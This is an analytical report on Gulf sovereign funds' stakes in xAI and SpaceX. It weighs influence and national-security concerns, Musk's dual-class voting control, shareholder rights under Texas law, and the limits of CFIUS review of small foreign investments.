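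There may also be Gulf investors whom nobody has counted. Elliott and Kaplan (2026), in *Before SpaceX IPO, Investors in China Secretly Acquired Stakes*, used records that their newsroom, ProPublica, had gone to court to obtain. They found that at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia had bought into SpaceX through Tomales Bay Capital, an American middleman firm. An entity linked to the Qatari royal family also took a stake. A royal relative's investment is not a state investment, but it shows that a list of sovereign funds can leave out other Gulf investors.

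SpaceX reportedly barred investors from China and Hong Kong from its listing, citing "regulatory and compliance risks", while Gulf funds reportedly ordered billions of dollars of stock. The company seems to share Sacks's view that Gulf investors are different from Chinese ones.

The worry about motives is strongest for the UAE, because a few people there control both state policy and investment. People familiar with the Biden administration's thinking said in 2023 that "the same few royals" in Abu Dhabi decide national security, foreign policy and international investment, The Spokesman-Review reported. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, is the obvious example. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that people call him the "spy sheikh". He also chairs G42, and his business empire includes two of Abu Dhabi's large state funds.

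One reason to fear the UAE's stake is that whatever MGX learns for ordinary commercial reasons could reach a man who also runs the country's security policy. This would be a concern even if MGX didn't buy shares in order to spy. It is an inference from the organisation chart, and no public evidence shows that information about xAI has reached him this way.

The China argument also mainly concerns Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, compiles press accounts of G42's past. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, built close relationships with Huawei and other companies associated with the Chinese military. US intelligence reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. G42 promised to sell its Chinese holdings, but reporting suggests it moved them to another investment firm.

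Some Republicans share the concern. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. Trump's Gulf deals in May 2025 raised the same fears. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted that it was unclear who would be able to use the chips. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has responded to such concerns by saying his country works with the United States, and with CFIUS in particular, to protect sensitive technology.

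G42 matters to xAI because it helped found MGX. The allegations do not involve Qatar's or Oman's funds, or Kingdom Holding. Owning shares in xAI does not by itself give MGX access to the company's technology. For xAI's secrets to reach China through MGX, MGX would first have to obtain them, either through some special right or through a data centre where the models run.

### The World Liberty Financial argument

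World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million, according to Senate Banking Democrats, who rely mainly on Wall Street Journal reporting. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

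A few months later, in May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, the xAI investor, would invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a steady value, in this case one dollar, and the company behind it can earn interest on the dollars that back it. At 4 per cent, $2 billion of USD1 would yield $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would receive about $30 million, by a Bloomberg estimate that the Democrats cite.

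The senators argue that this money compromises the people who are supposed to guard against foreign influence. CFIUS ultimately answers to the president. Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions since January 2025 that helped the UAE. Several concern chips or arms, but two involve CFIUS directly. It cleared G42's investment in the chip company Cerebras in March 2025. In May, less than a week after the USD1 deal, the Treasury announced a faster track for trusted foreign investors, which the UAE had long wanted. The list also includes MGX's 15 per cent stake in TikTok's American business. Together with its SpaceX shares, this stake gives MGX an interest in two of the largest social networks in the United States.

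The official answer is that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that no conflict of interest exists, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A trust can prevent a conflict if an independent manager keeps the owner from knowing what it holds, but Trump's children are not independent of him, and the family's stake in World Liberty is public knowledge. Witkoff had sold a $120 million stake in his property company but still owned World Liberty cryptocurrency in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

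Still, a list of favourable decisions after a payment does not show that the payment caused them. The administration has courted the whole Gulf, and in November 2025 it authorised chip exports to Saudi Arabia as well as the UAE, even though the Democrats allege no Saudi stake in World Liberty. A president who simply agreed with Sacks might have made most of the same choices. The Democrats write only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. In June 2026 five senior Democratic senators wrote to Republican committee chairs asking for hearings on whether the investment had influenced policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They want officials to testify under oath about what those officials knew of the payments. Such testimony would be better evidence of influence than the timing of the decisions.

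None of the ten decisions concerns xAI or SpaceX, but the affair makes it harder to trust that the government would have said so if MGX's stake were dangerous. It casts less doubt on the same assumption about Qatar, Oman or Saudi Arabia.

### The rival who conceded the danger and took the money

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The message is unusual because Amodei accepts most of the case against the money but still argues for taking it.

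He put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that without it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He wanted the investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors got no leverage over the company, but he doubted this would fully work. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give investors "some soft power" and make their later requests harder to resist. He also worried that the largest sums might not come "without agreeing to some of these other things".

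Amodei was openly reluctant about Gulf money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. A year earlier, Anthropic had turned down Saudi money on national-security grounds. Amodei blamed the change on competition, describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East".

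The memo shows an awkward link between the case for welcoming Gulf money and the case for fearing it. The more AI companies need the money, the stronger the main reason for taking it, but the more leverage they give the people who control it. Anyone who says that American AI can't do without Gulf capital and that the capital brings no influence has to explain how both can be true.

One possible explanation is competition among the investors. A company that needs a great deal of money may not depend on any particular fund if enough others want to invest. xAI's last round raised a third more than its target, which suggests that the company could have lost one or two investors without much difficulty. This explanation is weaker if several funds belong to the same ruler, or if the company also wants land, electricity and customers that only a government can provide.

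Anthropic soon had Gulf investors too. QIA joined its $13 billion round in September 2025, the same month Bloomberg Government reported the fund's investment in xAI. QIA invested again in Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, has stakes in three of the leading American labs: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It already had a stake in Anthropic when it co-led the company's $30 billion round, and it also joined the $65 billion round and bought more in the listing. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round as well, its fifth follow-on investment in that company.

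Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard for publishing a policy paper in May 2026 that warned of AI in the hands of authoritarian governments while Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. The charge would not apply to Musk in the same form, but the underlying question does. If authoritarian rule is the reason to keep AI away from Beijing, why may Abu Dhabi or Riyadh own part of a company that builds it?

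These overlapping stakes make it harder to believe that the Gulf funds are targeting xAI in particular. A fund that buys into every leading competitor looks like an investor that wants exposure to the whole industry and doesn't know who will win. But it also has a relationship with the managers of all three companies, who would know that if they upset the fund, it could put its next billion into a rival.

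A single company achieves little by refusing Gulf money if its competitors will accept it. Anthropic turned away the Saudi state in 2024, and less than two years later the Saudi state put $3 billion into xAI through HUMAIN. A company also cannot always choose its owners. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, Damac, a Dubai property group, bought about $50 million of them, according to Al-Monitor. This is an argument for common rules instead of leaving the decision to each company. Amodei made the same argument when he complained that without an industry-wide position Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".

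### Where the two sides really disagree

Both sides can accept that the disclosed stakes are small, that Musk can outvote everyone else, and that rulers appoint the people who run most of these funds. They disagree on five points.

Supporters of Gulf investment assume that the investors now own ordinary shares with ordinary rights. Critics suspect that some negotiated additional rights, such as briefings or access to data, and kept them after their xAI stock became SpaceX stock. Even one side letter promising regular technical briefings would undermine most arguments that the investment is passive.

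Brookings argued in 2022 that CFIUS could examine small foreign stakes in Twitter even after the deal had closed. But CFIUS may have no power over investors who have no access, board seats or say in decisions. The World Liberty affair also raises the question of whether the officials in charge would use the power if they had it.

Warren and Kim invoked the Pentagon's FOCI rules over Chinese investors in SpaceX. It is debatable whether those rules apply to a friendly government that owns about 1 per cent of the stock, or to a contractor whose owner depends on foreign governments for business elsewhere.

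Gulf governments offer capital, buy chips, host data centres and adopt American models, often in linked deals. Sacks sees this as a way for America to keep those governments close, while a critic would say it gives them leverage that no limit on shareholdings would reduce.

**Evidence of influence.** People who welcome the money can reasonably ask for one documented case in which xAI did something because a Gulf shareholder wanted it. Critics reply that soft power of the kind Amodei described leaves few documents, because managers who guess what an investor wants don't need to be asked. That may be right, but critics could use the same argument to dismiss any lack of evidence, so they need to say what evidence would show they were wrong. Their case would be stronger if xAI lost money on a decision that pleased a Gulf government, and weaker if it repeatedly displeased one without losing funding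 afterwards.

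## What rights the investors hold

An investor's rights can come from its shares or from a contract with the company. Rights attached to shares are written into the company's charter and end when the shares cease to exist. The Gulf investors' preferred shares in xAI became SpaceX Class A stock in February 2026, so the investors lost any rights attached to the preferred shares. Rights under a contract could have survived the conversion, depending on its wording.

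### What a late investor in xAI could have negotiated

A private company usually signs one long investors' rights agreement with all its larger shareholders, and sometimes short side letters with particular ones. A typical example is an *Amended and Restated Investors' Rights Agreement* (2022) from a Delaware company whose investors already had "registration rights, information rights and other rights" under a 2020 contract.

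| Right | What it usually gives | Where it usually sits | After the shares became SpaceX stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over changes to a class of shares | A say when the company wants to alter those shares or rank new ones above them | Charter | Gone with the preferred shares |
| Information rights | Accounts and budgets, sometimes meetings with managers | Contract | Depends on the wording |
| Right to join later rounds | A chance to keep the same percentage | Contract | Depends on the wording |
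| Board or observer seat | Board papers and discussions, plus a vote for a director | Charter or contract | A seat at xAI gave none at SpaceX |

Information rights don't normally cover model weights, source code or user records, though a company can promise more. An observer seat often reveals more, because an observer attends board meetings, though without a vote. Randy Glein of DFJ Growth, a venture investor in SpaceX, was an observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 until becoming a director in February 2026.

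Companies tend to reserve these rights for investors above a certain size. HUMAIN's $3 billion was about 1.3 per cent of xAI at its last private valuation. Given normal practice, it would be surprising if HUMAIN had invested that much without the right to see the accounts. HUMAIN calls itself a "significant minority shareholder", but that describes the size of its stake and doesn't show what rights it has.

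The evidence on xAI's board is similarly incomplete. The biographies in SpaceX's prospectus list Musk as a former xAI director and mention no xAI board seat for any other SpaceX director. But they cover only people who run SpaceX now, so they don't show whether a Gulf investor had a director or an observer on xAI's board.

Even a leaked agreement from 2024 might not show what rights the investors hold now, because companies tend to replace these contracts when new investors join. The electric-aircraft maker BETA Technologies, for example, signed one that "amends, restates and supersedes" a version from August 2025. If xAI did the same, the terms that all the investors accepted in the last round replaced whatever QIA agreed in December 2024, although a side letter to QIA alone might have stayed in force.

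### The Twitter information rights

In the best-known report of special access, The Washington Post reported in late 2022 that investors who had put $250 million or more into Musk's takeover of Twitter would get access to confidential company information. Prince Alwaleed's $1.9 billion rollover and Qatar's $375 million commitment both exceeded that threshold. "Confidential company information" could mean quarterly accounts or something much more sensitive.

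Three later events could have ended any such right. In March 2025 the investors swapped their X shares for xAI shares. A company's contracts normally continue after a takeover, but a right that lasted only while the investor owned X stock would have ended with the swap. The same problem arose in February 2026, when SpaceX absorbed xAI. The June listing was the most likely of the three to end the right. Investors' agreements usually end information rights when a company lists, because it starts publishing its accounts and US securities rules restrict what it can tell favoured shareholders in private.

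The 2022 rights have probably lapsed, at least in their original form, but they could still exist if someone renewed them. Securities rules allow a listed company to share inside information with an investor who agrees to keep it confidential, though that investor then can't freely trade the stock.

The SpaceX prospectus is weak evidence about what rights the investors hold. It discloses continuing contracts that xAI and X signed before the merger, but only those involving insiders, shareholders above the 5 per cent disclosure line, or their relatives and affiliates. It would not have to include a letter promising briefings to a fund with 0.3 per cent of the company.

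Any investor that received X's or xAI's confidential plans between 2022 and 2026 still knows them, even after the right that gave it access has ended. Old budgets quickly lose their value, but knowledge of how a company protects its systems may stay useful for longer.

### How many votes a Gulf stake carries

The shares that the Gulf investors hold now are much easier to describe, because SpaceX has published the rules. At the listing it expected to have 7.38 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 5.70 billion Class B shares, with ten. The votes work out like this:

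- Class A: 7.38 billion votes
- Class B: 5.70 billion × 10 = 56.96 billion votes
- All votes: 64.34 billion
- Musk: 0.85 billion Class A votes + 5.22 billion Class B shares × 10 = 53.04 billion, or 82.4 per cent
- PIF, with 1.1 per cent of the shares: 0.154 billion, or 0.24 per cent

If HUMAIN, Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed all voted with PIF, they would have about 0.4 per cent between them.

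The prospectus also gives a figure of 84.4 per cent for Musk, which includes 350 million Class B shares that he has an option to buy. Both percentages date from 3 June and have probably changed since. SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation of Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, the charter signed on 15 June, caps Class B shares at 5.325 billion, fewer than the prospectus counted as already outstanding. With Class B at that cap and the November share count, PIF would have 0.25 per cent of the votes, so the difference hardly matters for the Gulf investors.

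The Gulf investors also lack the votes to elect a director. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51 per cent of the board, rounded up, which is five of eight directors. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk decides the result because he holds 82.4 per cent of the votes. SpaceX has ruled out cumulative voting, which lets minority shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. Even with it, winning one of those three seats would take more than a quarter of the votes. None of the eight directors' biographies in the prospectus mentions a post with a Gulf investor.

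American investors have objected to these rules. CII told SpaceX that Class A buyers would have "little or no voice" even as their economic stake grew. CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, and two New York officials objected to about half a dozen of the rules, based on media reports, before the company had published them. Fortune (2026) reported that all of those rules then appeared in the filing.

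Class A holders have also lost some protections that Texas law gives shareholders by default. Unless a company opts out, changing its charter requires a two-thirds vote and a separate vote by any class of shareholders whose rights the change would affect. SpaceX opted out of both requirements, so a simple majority can change its charter, and only Class B kept a separate vote. An xAI investor that once had a veto over changes to its own shares could not now block such a change, even if every other Class A holder voted with it.

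The charter allows shareholders with enough votes to approve a measure by signing a written consent, so Musk can use his majority without holding a meeting. PIF might then have no chance to object in front of other shareholders before the decision is final.

The economic terms are fairer. All classes get the same dividends and, if someone buys the company, the same price per share. But Class A holders have no right to buy into later share issues, so a fund that wants to keep its percentage has to compete for new stock unless it has a separate contract.

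### Suing the directors and putting motions to a vote

Shareholders without enough votes can sometimes go to court instead. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, for example over a deal they approved that enriched one of them, and any money recovered goes to the company. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require a minimum holding of up to 3 per cent of the stock to bring such a suit. SpaceX set its minimum at 3 per cent, which was worth about $53 billion at the offer price.

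No Gulf investor with a published stake could meet the threshold alone. PIF would need roughly 253 million more shares, which would have cost about $38 billion at the end-September price. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director who runs the investment firm Valor, could meet it with the 503 million shares that Valor's vehicles hold.

Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the 3 per cent needed to sue. The Saudi holders together have at most 1.9 per cent, so they would need QIA, MGX and OIA to join them, and those three would have to own nearly as much as the size of xAI's funding rounds allows. It seems very unlikely that several Gulf governments would jointly sue Elon Musk's board, and doing so would not be covert influence. They would also have to show that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's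 powers.

A fund can still sue over its own losses without owning 3 per cent, but it has to bring the case alone, without a jury, and normally in the Texas Business Court. SpaceX warned investors that courts might not enforce all of these restrictions. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

The prospectus gives two different thresholds for shareholder proposals, the motions that investors put to a vote at a company's meetings. In its list of risks, SpaceX told investors that a proposer needs 3 per cent of the voting shares, about $53 billion. Nearly 200 pages later, it stated the requirement as either $1 million of stock or 3 per cent.

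The second version is almost certainly right. Parker's *S.B. No. 1057*, the Texas bill behind the rule, sets out the same two alternatives, and the law firm Haynes Boone reads the enacted section as requiring the lesser of them. For a company of SpaceX's size, the lesser is $1 million, or about 7,400 shares at the offer price. PIF owns more than 20,000 times that amount. The 3 per cent figure therefore probably doesn't prevent the Gulf funds from submitting a motion.

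The other conditions are stricter. A proposer must hold the shares for at least six months before the meeting and must solicit the holders of 67 per cent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold only 17.6 per cent of the votes in total, so the proposer must solicit Musk too. The motion can go to a vote without his support, but it can't pass without it.

Small shareholders have lost more from the Texas rule on shareholder proposals than the Gulf funds have. Under the equivalent federal rule, according to the law firm Jackson Walker, an investor can qualify to submit a proposal with $2,000 to $25,000 of stock, depending on how long they have held it. Texas requires far more but lets shareholders pool their holdings. For PIF, the practical value of a proposal would be publicity, which a state fund that wants to stay on good terms with Musk is unlikely to seek.

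Shareholders need 50 per cent of the shares to call a special meeting, the highest threshold Texas permits. They also have two modest rights to see records. Under the Texas corporate code, someone who has held shares for six months can ask to examine a company's books for a proper purpose, and any shareholder can inspect the list of those entitled to vote at a meeting. The list could help outsiders more than the funds, because any SpaceX shareholder could use it to look up the stake of QIA, OIA or MGX before the next annual meeting, provided the fund holds its shares in its own name and not through a bank or broker.

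### The Investors' Rights Agreement

SpaceX has its own Investors' Rights Agreement, dated August 2020. The only rights the prospectus describes under it are registration rights, which help early investors sell their stock.

Shares bought privately can be hard to sell until the company registers them with the Securities and Exchange Commission. From about the second week of December 2026, holders of a majority of the covered shares can ask SpaceX to register a sale of more than $250 million. Any party can also add its shares when SpaceX registers a sale of its own. SpaceX pays the costs except the selling fees. These rights don't help an investor influence the company and, if anything, make it easier to leave.

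The agreement covers about 9.2 billion shares, and SpaceX names Musk, Google, Valor and DFJ Growth as parties. Parties it doesn't name appear to hold roughly a billion shares or more. This estimate subtracts the disclosed holdings of Musk and Valor, and the most that Google and DFJ Growth could own without appearing in the list of large shareholders. A Gulf fund that bought SpaceX stock directly while the company was private, as Mubadala did, could be one of the unnamed parties. Funds that invested through xAI would be parties only if SpaceX added them later.

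Agreements like this one often include information rights too. SpaceX's summary lists none, which is consistent with the usual practice of ending these rights when a company goes public. But an investor could still hold them under a separate letter that the summary doesn't cover.

### If Musk sells or dies

All of this depends on Musk keeping his Class B shares. A Gulf fund could not take over his voting power by buying them, because they convert to Class A when sold to an outsider. The charter allows the company to issue new Class B shares only to Musk and to certain relatives, trusts and similar recipients.

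Under the charter, a Class B share also generally converts, losing nine of its ten votes, if its holder makes a binding agreement that gives someone else control over how it votes. The exceptions are agreements among Class B holders and certain arrangements that the board has approved. Outside these exceptions, Musk could not sign a contract to vote as PIF wished and keep his full voting power. He could still informally promise to consider a fund's wishes, which no charter can prevent.

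Based on the prospectus figures, if Musk sold only Class B shares, he would have to sell about 3.8 billion before he held less than half of all votes. That is nearly every Class B share he owns that isn't still subject to performance conditions. Even then, he would hold about three-quarters of the remaining Class B shares and could elect five of the eight directors. PIF's voting power would have doubled to 0.5 per cent.

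Class B holders elect the majority of the board as long as any Class B shares exist, and people other than Musk own about 480 million of them. It is a remote possibility, but if Musk sold more than nine-tenths of his own Class B shares, the other holders could choose most of the directors while owning less than 4 per cent of the company. SpaceX warned of this kind of change of control in its prospectus.

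SpaceX did not have to name most of the other Class B holders, and it reported after the listing that some of its older preferred stock had also converted into Class B. There is no evidence that a Gulf investor owns any Class B stock. The stakes that came through xAI are all Class A, and so are the 154 million shares in PIF's filing.

Class B shares carry ten votes each, and nothing in the charter ends the extra votes when Musk dies or after a set number of years. The shares keep those votes when they pass to family members, including ex-spouses and the descendants of siblings, or to family trusts and certain non-profits. The board can approve other transfers for succession planning.

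The main uncertainty is over 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. If SpaceX cancelled them after his death and the rest of his shares stayed with his family and trusts, his heirs would still have 78 per cent of the votes. They could outvote the Gulf funds as easily as Musk can now. But a trustee responsible for several heirs might care more than Musk does about finding a dependable buyer for a large block of stock, even though the buyer would get only Class A shares.

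### Does having no votes mean having no influence?

The people who dismiss the Gulf stakes are right about formal control. Still, the Gulf funds kept buying, and PIF probably spent billions of dollars on SpaceX stock in or around the listing, after the company had disclosed these terms. The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) reported that some investors saw giving up rights as a condition of investing. That would explain the Gulf purchases as well as anyone else's, without any hidden arrangement. But one would expect the same purchases from a fund that never planned to rely on votes, so they don't favour either side on their own.

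PIF could also seek influence by threatening to sell its shares, though the threat isn't very credible. Its stake equals more than a quarter of all the shares that SpaceX offered in its listing, so selling it quickly could push the price down. But SpaceX makes up about 80 per cent of PIF's reportable US stocks, so PIF would be hurting itself first. The threat also weakens as early investors become free to sell and billions more shares can trade.

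Small stakes also attract less scrutiny, an advantage that the voting figures don't show. SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review deals above $120,000 after the listing if they were with insiders, holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of common stock, or close relatives of either. PIF has about 2 per cent of Class A and HUMAIN less than half a per cent. HUMAIN's shareholding would therefore not make a new data-centre contract subject to the committee's approval, however large the contract, but a 6 per cent stake would. A large contract may still need other approvals.

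Musk's control can also work in an investor's favour. The charter lets the board create preferred stock with whatever votes and privileges it chooses, without shareholder approval. If SpaceX wanted $20 billion from Abu Dhabi and Abu Dhabi wanted a veto in return, Musk's board could in principle agree. Stock exchange rules require a shareholder vote on some very large share issues, but Musk could win that vote by himself. The company would, however, have to file the terms of the new stock publicly.

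An observer seat or a programme of private briefings might never become public. The charter still refers to board observers, who have no vote and so don't appear in the prospectus's list of directors.

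## Whether CFIUS can review these stakes

A nonvoting observer seat at SpaceX would be enough to let CFIUS review a Gulf fund's whole stake. A much larger stake can fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if it carries no such right. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the rule behind the present system, sets no minimum deal size, although some commenters on the draft had asked for one.

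CFIUS gets its power from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and the detailed rules are in Part 800 of title 31 of the federal regulations. Congress wrote the committee into statute in 2007 amid concern over a UAE-based company's plan to buy the commercial operations of six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

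Even if CFIUS can review a deal, the president can block it only if there is credible evidence that the investor might threaten national security and no other law adequately addresses the risk.

### Who counts as a foreign person

Every Gulf investor in xAI is a "foreign person" under these rules. The definitions, which CustomsMobile's *Title 31* reproduces, cover foreign nationals, foreign governments and their agencies, foreign companies, and any business that one of them can control. QIA, OIA and PIF are state entities, Prince Alwaleed is a Saudi national, and Kingdom Holding, HUMAIN and MGX are foreign companies. Investing through an American subsidiary would not change this, because a US company under foreign control is also a foreign person.

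CFIUS's authority to review Kingdom Holding's stake does not depend on whether the company ever acts for the Saudi state. State ownership matters only for one of the mandatory filings and for judging how risky a stake is.

### When a small stake amounts to control

CFIUS considers a foreign investor to control a company if the investor has the power to decide important matters there, whether or not it uses that power. The definition in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* gives examples of such matters, including selling the main assets, approving the budget, ending significant contracts and dismissing senior managers.

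The CFIUS rules set no fixed percentage of votes for control. An investor with 7 per cent has control if it can terminate the company's significant contracts, and one with 9 per cent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control as long as its other rights are ordinary minority protections.

No Gulf investor comes close to control through its shares. CFIUS can consider investors together if they act in concert or belong to the same state, so it could combine the stakes of PIF and HUMAIN. But even combined, all the Saudi holders have far too few votes to decide anything Musk opposes.

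The remaining way for a Gulf investor to gain control is by contract. Under the CFIUS rules, most of the protections that a late investor in a private company usually negotiates don't count as control. These include a right to buy new shares to avoid dilution and a veto over changes to the investor's own class of stock. A right to block xAI's choice of data-centre partner could count as control, but nothing public suggests that a Gulf investor had one, and Musk seems unlikely to have granted it.

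### The rights that bring a smaller stake under review

Without control, CFIUS can review only a covered investment. The company must be a TID US business, and the investment must give the investor at least one of these:

- access to material non-public technical information
- a board seat, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or critical infrastructure

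"Technical information" means unpublished know-how needed to make a critical technology, or unpublished knowledge of how critical infrastructure works, including its weak points. It doesn't include financial information, or a notice that the company has completed a prototype if the notice leaves out the technical details. HUMAIN probably has a right to see xAI's accounts, given its $3 billion investment, but that right would not bring its stake within CFIUS's jurisdiction. The Treasury Department explained in 2020 that a right to see technical information counts as soon as the investor has it, even if the investor never uses it.

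That definition does not cover user data. A fund with a right to read private messages on X would hold no "technical information", which is odd, since access to Twitter's data was a main worry about the 2022 takeover. CFIUS would probably have to argue that a fund entitled to demand the messages takes part in decisions about releasing them. That argument looks reasonable, because the rules treat decisions about access to personal data as substantive.

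An investor can be involved in a decision without having a veto. An official example in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301* counts a 4 per cent investor as involved because the company must consult it before licensing a critical technology to others. The definition of involvement covers the "ability" to participate as well as the right. CFIUS could therefore try to argue that an investor whom Musk habitually consults about X's privacy policy is involved, even without a contract. The investor's lawyers would reply that this influence came from knowing Musk and not from the investment.

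When its authority over a deal is unclear, CFIUS tends to prevail. It initially decides the limits of its own power, and the courts defer to it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025).

### What the passive-investment exemption covers

CFIUS cannot review a stake of 10 per cent or less as a control deal if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. To qualify, the investor must have no control rights, none of the rights listed above and no other purpose, and must do nothing inconsistent with being passive. It may still vote its shares, so a holding of SpaceX's Class A stock can count as passive under this rule even though it would not meet the White House's stricter 2025 description.

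PIF's apparent purchases in or around the listing resemble an official example of a purchase CFIUS cannot review, in which a foreign company buys 7 per cent of a TID business on the open market, purely as an investment.

HUMAIN would have more trouble with the exemption. It announced a data centre with xAI about two months before it bought the shares, so it would struggle to show that it had no purpose other than passive investment. Even without the exemption, CFIUS could review the stake only if it found that HUMAIN could control the company or had one of the listed rights. A fund with strategic motives can therefore hold a stake that CFIUS has no power to review.

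CFIUS mostly cannot review loans, unless they bring rights typical of shares, such as a board seat, or an imminent default would give the lender part of the company. It also cannot review ordinary commercial contracts. In one official example, a foreign company licenses military-vehicle technology from an American manufacturer, which is not a covered transaction. The Commerce and State Departments regulate such transfers through export controls.

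By the same reasoning, HUMAIN's data-centre agreement would not give CFIUS jurisdiction on its own. CFIUS could review the agreement if the parties had moved a right into it from the share agreement to avoid a review, because CFIUS can review any arrangement designed to evade the law.

### Gulf money in American funds

A Gulf investor can also own part of SpaceX indirectly, as a limited partner in an American fund. Limited partners put in money and a general partner manages it. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment if several conditions are met. The general partner must not be foreign and must have sole charge of the fund. Neither the limited partner nor the committee can control the fund's investment decisions, and the limited partner can't be able to dismiss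 the general partner on its own. The limited partner also can't receive technical information or any of the other listed rights in the company the fund has invested in.

CFIUS's power to review the stake that the Qatari royal-linked entity took in SpaceX through Tomales Bay Capital would also depend on the terms. CFIUS probably cannot review the stake if the entity got only a share of the returns, but can if the entity also got unpublished rocket designs.

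QIA and PIF can't use this provision for money they manage themselves. When commenters complained that it left out state-owned funds, the Treasury Department replied that the provision was for passive partners in funds that someone else manages. A sovereign fund could still rely on it for an investment in another manager's fund.

### No exemption for the Gulf states

CFIUS lists four countries whose qualifying investors are exempt from its reviews of non-controlling stakes: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The list includes no Gulf state.

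The Treasury chose these countries largely for their intelligence-sharing and defence ties with the United States, as it explains in *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations*. Even if David Sacks is right that the Gulf states honour their security agreements, that does not give their funds this exemption. The Treasury also warned in 2020 against treating a lack of exempt status as a finding that an investor is dangerous.

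### When investors have to file

Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but many investors file because CFIUS normally doesn't reopen a deal it has cleared. Filing is mandatory in two situations, both of which require a covered transaction in a TID US business.

The duty aimed at state-backed investors has thresholds far above any Gulf stake in SpaceX. A single foreign government must hold at least 49 per cent of the investor, and the investor must acquire at least 25 per cent of the votes in the American company, the level set in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. To reach 25 per cent, PIF would need roughly 100 times its present votes. The Treasury Department declined in 2020 to explain how to count voting interests when shares carry unequal votes, but even if each share counted equally, PIF would need about 23 times its present holding. Kingdom Holding would also fail the state-ownership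 test, because PIF's stake in it is far below 49 per cent.

The duty to file for critical technology has no minimum stake. It applies if the American company makes a critical technology that would need a US export authorisation to go to the investor or to anyone who holds 25 per cent or more of the investor. For Kingdom Holding, that would include Prince Alwaleed. Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes. A September 2020 rule in the Federal Register introduced this licensing test in place of a list of industries.

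Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty for missing a mandatory filing at $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $3 billion purchase like HUMAIN's, that would be $3 billion.

### xAI alone, with X, and inside SpaceX

**xAI in 2024.** It is doubtful whether xAI was a TID US business when it sold its Series B and Series C shares. It trained its models on advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips, but the rules apply to companies that make or develop critical technologies, and xAI only used the chips. Some encryption software is also export-controlled, so xAI might have qualified if it wrote its own, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

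xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, was not clearly critical infrastructure either. The list of covered infrastructure includes data centres at the landing points of undersea cables, but Memphis is inland.

Personal data offers a better argument. The rules cover companies that hold health data or some kinds of financial data on more than a million identifiable people. They also cover companies with a demonstrated plan to collect such data on that scale as part of their main product. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, but most people were then using Grok through X, which was still a separate company. CFIUS could have argued that xAI qualified, though xAI would have had a decent counterargument.

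xAI's merger with X in March 2025 removed most of the doubt about whether it holds sensitive personal data under the CFIUS rules. Private messages between users fall into that category if a primary purpose of the service is to let people communicate, and X had far more users than the threshold of one million. A parent company is covered even if a subsidiary stores the data. Conversations with Grok fit the category less well because one of the parties is a machine.

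X's phone numbers and login records identify people, but by themselves they are not on the list of sensitive categories. Encrypted messages are also excluded unless the company can decrypt them. The case therefore depends heavily on messages that X can read.

From this date, a Gulf stake in xAI that came with an observer seat would have been a covered investment. The investor would probably not have had to file, though, because user data alone doesn't trigger the filing requirement for critical technology. Encryption software would have made little difference, since the rules waive the filing for software that qualifies for the standard encryption exception.

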